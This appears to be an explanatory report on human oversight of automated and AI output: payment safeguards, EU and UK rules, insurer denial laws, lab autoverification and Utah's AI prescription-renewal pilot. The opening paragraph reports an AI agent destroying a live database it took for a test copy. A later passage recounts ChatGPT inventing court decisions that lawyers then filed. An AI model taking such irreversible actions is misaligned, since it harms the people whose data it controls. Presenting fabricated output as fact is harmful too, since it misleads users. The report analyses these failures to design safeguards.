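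In another case, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. There is much less evidence for this report than for the PocketOS case, which both the customer and the hosting company described.

Human approval would be practical for actions like these because live databases rarely need deleting. The agent would have to specify in its request that the database was live, since a developer who thought it was working on a test copy might otherwise approve the deletion. If the agent also asked permission for hundreds of harmless actions, the developer might start approving everything without reading. It is better to give the agent access only to the test copy, and require approval for the few live changes that people could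 not easily undo.

### Protection without reading every item

Value limits restrict how much the software can release. A cap on single payments would stop an absurd amount such as Citigroup's $81 trillion entry, but it would not have stopped Knight's millions of small trades. Stopping those required a cap on the total. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second.

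Delaying release gives people time to find a fault before it does harm. If software holds each output for *d* hours and staff stop the software after *t* hours, only the outputs from the first *t* − *d* hours take effect. In the earlier payment example, a 48-hour delay would reduce the overpayment from $28,800 to $9,600, because only 24 hours of wrong payments would go out. If staff found the fault within 48 hours, there would be no wrong payments. A delay is no use for an urgent insulin dose, and it achieves little if nobody looks for problems while the outputs are held.

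A delay that relies on the affected person to object works only if the notice reaches them. Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal before collection began, but the agency sent notices to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. Many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

Being able to undo a change reduces the damage after release. This requires a record of what the software changed and a copy of the earlier data, kept where the same fault cannot destroy it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay and undo to every route and delayed the deletion of backups. Payments are harder to reverse because the recipient may already have spent the money.

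Duplicate checks stop software from carrying out the same instruction twice. The sender gives each instruction its own number, and the receiving system refuses any number it has already processed. Comparing amounts alone would work less well, because a firm may owe the same supplier $500 twice. If a fault creates new instructions with new numbers, the organisation also needs to compare the instructions going in with those coming out. Knight had no such check on its router, which received 212 orders and sent out millions.

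An automatic stop halts the software when its behaviour goes outside a normal range, for example if releases per hour triple or the receiving system suddenly rejects a tenth of them. A tighter setting lets fewer errors through but causes more needless interruptions. Staff also need to know in advance who may restart the system and when to disconnect it instead of attempting a repair. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on this.

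None of these protections would reliably have caught the income-averaging errors in Michigan or Australia, because the debts were plausible amounts, each was a separate case, and the software issued them as its owners intended. Staff would have had to take a few cases and check what the person had earned in the relevant weeks, using payslips or employers' weekly records, since averaging the wages again would give the same wrong answer. With 44% of findings wrong, as in Michigan's investigator group, a random sample of ten would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one error.

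## What law and regulators require of the final step

In Michigan and Australia, governments used software to accuse people of owing money, often before anyone had checked what they had earned in the relevant weeks. European Union law restricts such automated decisions, some American states bar insurers from letting software refuse treatment, and courts fine lawyers who file AI-drafted documents without checking them. Rules for drug manufacturing, by contrast, discourage people from copying critical data by hand.

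An organisation can usually meet both sets of demands by having a person review each output and software transfer it, because the first group concerns judging and the factory rules mainly concern copying. Selective release is harder to reconcile with these demands, because some of the rules require a person to look at every case.

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention,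 give their own view and contest the result.

Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, so adding a human reviewer seems to take a decision outside it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

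The court held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left people without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never objects.

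According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the score counted as a decision because of the finding about how banks behaved. The judgment therefore doesn't make every score a decision. It also concerned an agency and a separate lender, not a reviewer and a software tool in the same company. But on the same reasoning, a company would struggle to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who almost always follows the software.

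A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the machine. If the software is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer will accept about 98% of its outputs. To show that its reviewers really decide, a company needs to know what they do when the output is wrong. It can test this by planting errors.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The EU has postponed the duties for both groups. Those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

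The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

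Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, so organisations can release some outputs without that approval, provided the GDPR also allows it.

The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may simply follow it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it is considered disproportionate. A wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit, so the waiver could remove the second reviewer from some of the highest-stakes cases.

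Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the Act's uneven division of responsibility for the problem between the developer and the organisation using the system. The developer must make awareness possible, but the organisation controls workload and staffing.

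The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation itself to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could appoint qualified people, train them and still not know whether they notice errors.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

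The most detailed current guidance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator. The United Kingdom amended its own version of the GDPR in 2025. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". British organisations can therefore automate more decisions than EU organisations can, though stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

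The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains when a decision counts as automated decision-making (ADM). Human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". The ICO's criteria largely match those in the AI Act and amount to four conditions that an organisation can check.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How an organisation can fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
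| Authority | Discretion to change the outcome | Reviewers need a manager's approval to disagree with the software, as CSG proposed in Michigan |
| Competence | Training in how the system works and where it fails | A doctor reviews refusals in a specialty they don't know |
| Information | The relevant data behind the decision | A clerk sees an extracted fee but not the contract |
| Time | A chance to act before the decision takes effect, and long enough to use it | Doctors sign denials after an average of 1.2 seconds |

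The guidance is clearer about when the review must happen than about how long it should take, but an organisation can work out the time needed for itself. A reviewer with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If reading a file takes six minutes, the reviewer can properly examine only 70 cases a day, whatever their authority and training.

Some common kinds of human involvement don't count under these rules. According to the ICO, designing the system is not enough, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Typing in the data for the software to process is not enough either. Manual re-entry is therefore not a substitute for review.

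Spot checks are also not enough, because some decisions go out without human review. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims, releases 800 and sends 200 to a caseworker. Even if the caseworker reviews those 200 carefully, the other 800 are automated decisions. In the UK, the agency would have to provide the legal safeguards for all 800, including a way for people to contest the result. In the EU, one of the Article 22 exceptions would also have to apply.

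These rules cover only significant decisions about people. They do not cover extracting a fund's management fee or applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. They therefore do not apply to much of the final step in accounting and software development.

A separate right to human intervention applies after an automated decision. In an earlier article, the ICO quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under that guidance, the reviewer must have the "authority and capability to change the decision" and must consider everything relevant, including new information from the person affected. The review can correct a decision the organisation has already made, but only if the person affected knows to ask for it.

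The British guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Practice seems to lag behind the criteria, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Refusing treatment and signing court papers

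Some American states have set stricter rules for one type of decision, a health insurer's refusal to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves these refusals for a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues. Insurers may still use AI to help assess requests, but the software must account for the patient's own circumstances and cannot make the refusal. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, a medical director must personally review each such denial and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

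These laws apply to refusals, so insurers can still approve requests automatically. This is a form of selective release in which cases go to a person based on the software's proposed decision rather than its confidence score. If software would approve 9,000 of 10,000 requests, clinicians need to review only the other 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours instead of 1,667. Reviewing only the refusals makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

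Requiring a doctor to sign a denial does not guarantee a real review, since doctors were already signing Cigna's denials in batches. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement addresses the problem more directly, but to enforce it a regulator would need records of how long each review took and what the doctor opened. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

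Existing law has been enough for courts to deal with lawyers who file invented citations. Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer in a lawsuit against an airline used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, who had not checked the cases, signed the papers. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

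In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 for a document that cited cases invented by AI. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on it and they had not checked it. A signer can therefore be liable without having drafted any of the document.

That seems fair for invented cases, which a lawyer can easily look up. It would be harder to justify if the AI had left out a relevant case, since checking the draft's citations would not reveal the omission. The fines cover only false citations that a judge or opponent noticed, so they don't show how often lawyers check.

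### Copying data in medicine factories

Medicine makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for producing medicines safely and consistently. Annex 11 of these rules covers computer systems. The version in force, from 2011, requires an additional accuracy check by either a second person or validated software when someone enters critical data by hand.

A proposed revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, goes further and discourages manual copying. EU regulators and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, issued the draft for consultation in July 2025. When critical data routinely moves between systems, such as from a laboratory instrument to a database, the draft says the transfer should where possible use "validated interfaces rather than … manual transcriptions". A company that still copies by hand would need effective measures to protect the data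 from errors.

The draft calls for software that warns users about implausible values in manual entries. This may be weaker than the 2011 check, because a second person comparing the entry with the original might notice a wrong but plausible value that the software would accept. Companies might keep the second person anyway to meet the general duty to protect copied data.

Under the draft, a computer system that replaces a manual operation must not increase the overall risk. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a companion draft on AI, similarly requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company must first measure how often its current typists and reviewers make mistakes, which could be as demanding as testing the model.

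Annex 22 covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Companies should not use generative AI, including language models, in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Adding a human reviewer does not lift this restriction. In less critical applications, qualified staff must make sure the output is suitable.

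A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can be wrong every time, but inspectors can reproduce its mistakes and better predict its later behavior from the company's test results. If a language model's answers vary, passing a test once is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next run.

If a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the draft also requires it to monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the company may have to review or test every output. The AI Act and the ICO describe the conditions a reviewer needs, but the PIC/S draft comes closest to asking for evidence that the reviewer performs well.

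Neither draft is final. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had yet to examine them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's minutes of a June 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. The restriction on language models could still change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026) says the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing these models.

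### Who takes the blame

Requiring a named person to finish the work can make that person the easiest one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system and its makers.

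Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame fell on them. Elish examined a few well-known accidents, so her work explains how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often.

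A clinician who signs AI-drafted notes could end up in the same position. The hospital chooses the scribe and sets the number of appointments, and the vendor decides how the scribe summarises a visit. If the scribe omits an allergy, the note still carries the clinician's signature. Ghaith and colleagues consider it risky to sign other people's charts without a full review, and they warn that courts can hold physicians accountable for errors involving technology just as for a missed diagnosis.

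The reply is that a named signer keeps responsibility traceable. Without one, the vendor can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the software, and the patient may be unable to hold anyone responsible. Electronic records also make it harder to deny what happened, since they store the time of nearly every change. Ghaith and colleagues describe a case in which timestamps proved that a physician had added to a patient's chart after the patient died.

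A named signer isn't necessarily liable for all the damages. In *Tracy v Freund*, another case in the same review, a man with chest pain left hospital against medical advice and died a week later. The jury was able to divide the fault, and it held the physician responsible for half the damages, or $2.7 million. Where the law allows it, a court could similarly divide responsibility among a reviewer, an employer and a software vendor.

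To divide responsibility fairly, investigators need to know what the reviewer saw, how much time they had, which version of the software was running, and who set the threshold for release, as well as who signed off. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since Michigan's system made fraud findings for 22 months.

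Some rules already place responsibility on organizations involved before the final step. The SCHUFA judgment put duties on the agency that calculated the score, even though the bank refused the loan. Under the draft Annex 11, a medicine maker remains fully responsible for its systems even if a supplier tests or runs them. An operator who approved a bad output could still be at fault, but the company would also have to explain why it had trusted the system.

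## How organisations choose in practice

The law usually leaves organisations some choice about which outputs a person must check. Clinical laboratories let software release results that pass fixed rules. A project linking a hospital with care homes in the American Midwest divided the work by type of information. Utah allowed an AI system to handle prescription renewals, provided doctors reviewed an initial batch.

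### Releasing laboratory results by rule

When an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, it sends the result to the laboratory's computer, so nobody has to retype it. A technologist can then check each result before it goes to the doctor. With *autoverification*, software releases any result that passes all the laboratory's rules and holds the rest for a technologist. The main rules are:

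- **Instrument flags.** The software holds a result if the analyser reports a problem, such as too little blood, a clot, or burst red cells, which leak potassium and make the reading too high.
- **Range.** It holds results above or below set limits, which may depend on the patient's age and sex.
- **Change from the last result.** It holds a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one. Laboratories call this a delta check.

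Suppose a laboratory's software releases potassium results between 3.0 and 5.8 mmol/L unless they have changed by more than 1.0 within three days. A patient's result was 3.9 yesterday and is 5.2 today. Today's result is within the range and the analyser reports no problem, but the change of 1.3 is too large, so the software holds it. The technologist then has to work out whether the patient's condition has changed, something went wrong with the sample, or the tube contains another patient's blood.

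The limits for automatic release often need to be wider than the normal range. Laboratories usually define the normal range as the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any given test. If 20 tests were independent, only about 36% of healthy people would be inside the range on all of them. With limits wide enough to include 99.5% of healthy people on each test, about 90% would pass all 20.

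The share of results a laboratory releases automatically therefore depends on its limits and its patients. An intensive care unit will produce more exceptions than a clinic for healthy outpatients. A laboratory can raise its release rate just by widening its limits, so a high rate shows that the rules save work but not that they catch errors.

These rules test only whether a result is plausible, so a wrong result can pass. If somebody swaps two patients' tubes and both patients have potassium near 4.0, both results will pass. Testing for more substances gives the delta check more chances to detect the swap. If each of ten independent tests had a 20% chance of showing a suspicious change, at least one would do so 89% of the time. But the delta check can't help with a new patient, who has no earlier result.

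An analyser that drifts slowly could also make every result slightly wrong without breaking any of these rules. Laboratories therefore run control samples with known values, and can stop automatic release if the control results are wrong. A laboratory has to examine results that passed to find out how many errors still get through. Repeating a test on the same tube can reveal a measurement error, but detecting a swapped tube requires a fresh sample from the patient.

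A machine-learning model can replace some of the fixed limits and learn to recognise an unlikely combination of values even if each is acceptable by itself. For example, contamination with one common tube additive raises a sample's potassium and lowers its calcium. But a model trained on technologists' past decisions will also learn to release the errors they missed. Training it on samples with known faults avoids this problem if those faults resemble the ones that happen in practice.

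Organisations could use similar rules for some AI output. An accounting team could hold for review any extracted management fee that is above 3% or differs from the same fund's fee last year. The rules would be much less useful for a clinical note, since most of its statements have no normal range.

### Allergies and medicines

Gottumukkala built a link between hospital and care-home records that holds medication data for a clinician to review. Its design allows software to add the simpler allergy data directly. Medication data is harder to match because the two systems may write a dose, unit and frequency in many different ways.

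Holding the medicines prevents an unreviewed entry from leading directly to a wrong dose, but a patient could miss a necessary medicine if nobody reviews the list promptly.

Ease of matching is a reasonable guide to how often a transfer will go wrong, but not to how much harm an error would do. A missing record of a penicillin allergy, for example, could kill a patient. Adding allergies without review is therefore reasonable only if testing shows that the transfer almost never loses or changes one.

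The project began with medicines at one care facility in Luverne, Minnesota, and later expanded to nine more. Gottumukkala required the transferred data to be 100% accurate. The evidence consists of system tests and positive user feedback, without a count of errors before and after, so it better supports the claim that the link is usable than the claim that it is safer.

### Utah's prescription renewals

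Utah's pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew residents' prescriptions, a decision that normally belongs to a licensed clinician. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months while the system did so. The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot is meant to help patients who struggle to get renewals because of cost or a shortage of clinicians.

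A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software compares the label with prescription records in the Surescripts network and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

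The software may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the pilot also excludes injectables, ADHD medicines and pain management drugs. The last exclusion can't cover all painkillers, because the agreement's list of approved drugs includes ibuprofen and celecoxib.

That list of about 190 drugs ranges from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which could be much more dangerous to renew wrongly. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

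### How large the first batch should be

Under the original agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal afterwards. They would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, which does not match the agreement.

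The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

The change makes the evidence much stronger. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have little more than one. If there were nine groups of medicines, each would have about 28 prescriptions, and finding no errors in 28 would rule out only error rates above about 10%. Finding no errors in 250 prescriptions per group would rule out rates above about 1.2%. Even then, a common drug could make up most of a group's prescriptions and leave a rarer one almost untested.

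Utah has set different terms for other pilots. Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, must reach set rates of agreement with doctors, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's software goes beyond renewals and prescribes acne treatments itself. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software is limited to eight medicines applied to the skin, which can cause redness or peeling but rarely anything worse.

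| Pilot | Doctors review before release | Doctors review after release | Later checks | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

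Nolla's smaller batch makes sense if its mistakes do less harm. A hundred reviews without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software referred the other 28% of requests instead of approving them, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

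Out of 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor approved 66 of them and questioned six. In about two cases, neither doctor was satisfied. Of the 28 requests that the software referred to a doctor, about nine did not need to be referred.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour because only the disagreements got a second opinion. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, no second doctor checked it. The doctors also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

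Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of Legion's 98% requirement if both pilots measure agreement the same way. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. If two doctors agree only about 91% of the time on such cases, software could reach 98% only if the cases were easier or the reviewers deferred to it. A very high agreement requirement could therefore reward careless review.

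Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more of the requests it had wrongly referred. This would save doctors' time, but the 91% figure applies to the more cautious version, so the company would need new reviews to show that the adjusted system was as safe.

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where doctors and the software disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

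The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the service with doctors reviewing prescriptions, but it is little evidence of how safe automatic renewal would be, because doctors were still approving every prescription seven months after the launch.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They argued that a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions at every renewal, and that without this a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

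The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This answers the objection only for the first phase. For later phases, the state relies on the software's questions, its referrals to doctors, and a limit on how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

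The board compared the software with a careful reassessment, but Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the software may ask patients more questions than they usually get. A fair test would measure how often ordinary renewals go wrong, but neither the board's letter nor the state's reply gives that figure.

The board did gain more influence. The state set up a joint working group with it, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes a further group of pilots that also involve outside evaluators. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, still opposes AI practising medicine by itself and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors.

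In the later phases, each renewal will still carry a doctor's name, even though no doctor will have read it before release. The state's AI office says this keeps an accountable practitioner behind every order. But the agreement protects doctors from professional discipline if they are involved only as the named prescriber, although patients can still sue. The name therefore helps a patient find someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone judged the individual case.

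### What the organisations weighed

Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. Severity matters as much as the error rate because expected loss is the product of the two. A $10,000 error in one of every 1,000 outputs causes the same average loss as a $100 error in one of every ten. Even when the average loss is low, an organisation may insist on review wherever a single error could kill someone.

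Whether an error can be reversed depends on how soon somebody finds it. If a doctor reviews a 90-day renewal within a week of its release, the patient has taken only about seven days' worth of the medicine. A week may be soon enough for a cholesterol drug that no longer suits the patient, but not for a drug that interacts dangerously with another. Reviewing outputs after release is therefore most useful when harm builds up slowly.

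Errors also take less work to catch when the output is easy to check, such as a fee the software has extracted from a document. But a doctor who doubts the software's account of a patient may have to call the patient. If checking is slow and reviewers miss most errors anyway, the organisation may do better to limit the software to safer tasks than to add a reviewer.

High volume makes automation worthwhile and also supplies the evidence to justify it. A medicine group with ten renewals a month would take more than two years to reach 250, and doctors would keep handling its renewals until then. This is inconvenient, but the burden is small because there are so few.

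Stable inputs make an automated step easier to trust. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (Hinchcliff, Just and colleagues, 2012) describes software that extracts results from lung function reports at Northwestern University in Chicago. A machine generates the reports, and their format had not changed for more than ten years. The researchers wrote 39 text patterns that find 107 pieces of information in each report.

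In a comparison covering 100 patients, the software's output and data that a research assistant had typed by hand differed on six of 1,100 values. The assistant was wrong each time, despite entering everything twice. Two of the mistakes were in patients' record numbers, which could link a correct result to the wrong person. The database eventually held more than 43,000 tests, which would take over 1,400 hours to type at two minutes each.

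The software's perfect score on 1,100 values is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change in layout could affect many values in the same report. If we count the 100 reports instead of the values, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of reports contain an error. Hinchcliff and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have to revise the software if the report format changed. Contracts from hundreds of law firms would vary far more in format, even if each was easy for a person to read.

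### An illustrative comparison

As an illustration, suppose an organisation processes 1,000 AI-extracted records a day, each with 12 fields. The AI makes an error in 2% of records, so 20 are wrong. A reviewer takes three minutes per record, catches 70% of the wrong ones and never introduces an error into a correct one. Anyone who retypes the records gets 0.29% of fields wrong, the average for single entry in clinical research.

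Full review catches 14 of the 20 wrong records and leaves six. With direct transfer, those six are the only errors. If typing errors are independent, retyping introduces errors into about 3.4% of records. That adds about 34 wrong records, for a total of about 40.

Suppose that under selective release the software sends the reviewer half of the records, containing 80% of the errors. The reviewer sees 16 wrong records and catches about 11. The five they miss and the four released without review leave about nine wrong records uncorrected.

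| Arrangement | Wrong records a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review then re-entry | About 40 | 50 hours, plus typing |
| Review then direct transfer | 6 | 50 hours |
| Selective release | About 9 | 25 hours |
| Automatic release | 20 | None, apart from audits |

Automatic release leaves half as many wrong records as review with retyping, even though nobody looks for the AI's mistakes. To find where this stops being true, let *e* be the share of records the AI gets wrong and *q* the share in which a typist makes an error. Automatic release is more accurate if:

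*e* < 0.3*e* + (1 − 0.3*e*)*q*

With *q* at 3.4%, new typing errors outnumber the AI errors that the reviewer catches only when the AI errs in fewer than about 4.8% of records, or 4.9% if one ignores the few records that contain both kinds of error.

This result depends heavily on whether typing errors cluster. In the Tamil Nadu survey, typing errors appeared in only about a third as many records as the independence formula predicts. If the same were true here, retyping would spoil about 12 records instead of 34. Review with retyping would then leave 18 wrong records, slightly fewer than automatic release, and the break-even point would fall to about 1.7%. Direct transfer after review would still be better than either.

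The gap between full review and selective release is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the reviewer introduced errors into 0.5% of correct records, both methods would leave about 11 records wrong. Selective release would leave fewer errors than full review if the lighter workload raised the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to above 87.5%.

If the original assumptions hold, the choice between reviewing all the records and reviewing only the riskier half depends on how much harm an error does. At $60 an hour, reviewing the riskier half costs $1,500 a day and catches about 11 errors, or roughly $130 per error. Reviewing the other half costs another $1,500 but catches only about three more, at about $540 each. That is worth paying if a typical error delays a patient's treatment, but not if a typical error is a misspelled street name.

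When direct transfer isn't available, retyping can also be the better choice if AI errors cost much more than typing slips. Suppose a typing slip costs $20 on average, while an AI error costs $1,000 because the AI tends to confuse one customer with another. Automatic release would cost $20,000 a day in errors. Review with retyping would leave twice as many wrong records but cost only about $6,700 a day, because the reviewer would catch most of the AI's errors.

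The daily averages leave out shared faults, such as an interface error that puts the wrong value in every record. Over 250 working days, automatic release would leave 5,000 wrong records and review with retyping about 10,000. A fault that corrupted every automatically transferred record would cancel that difference in just over five days. Review followed by direct transfer would lose its advantage over retyping after about nine days if the fault corrupted records after the reviewer had approved them.

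A small daily check can greatly reduce this risk. Comparing ten records in the receiving system with their sources takes about half an hour a day and will reveal a fault that affects every record on the first day. If the fault affects only 5% of records, the chance of finding it is 40% on the first day and 92% within five days.
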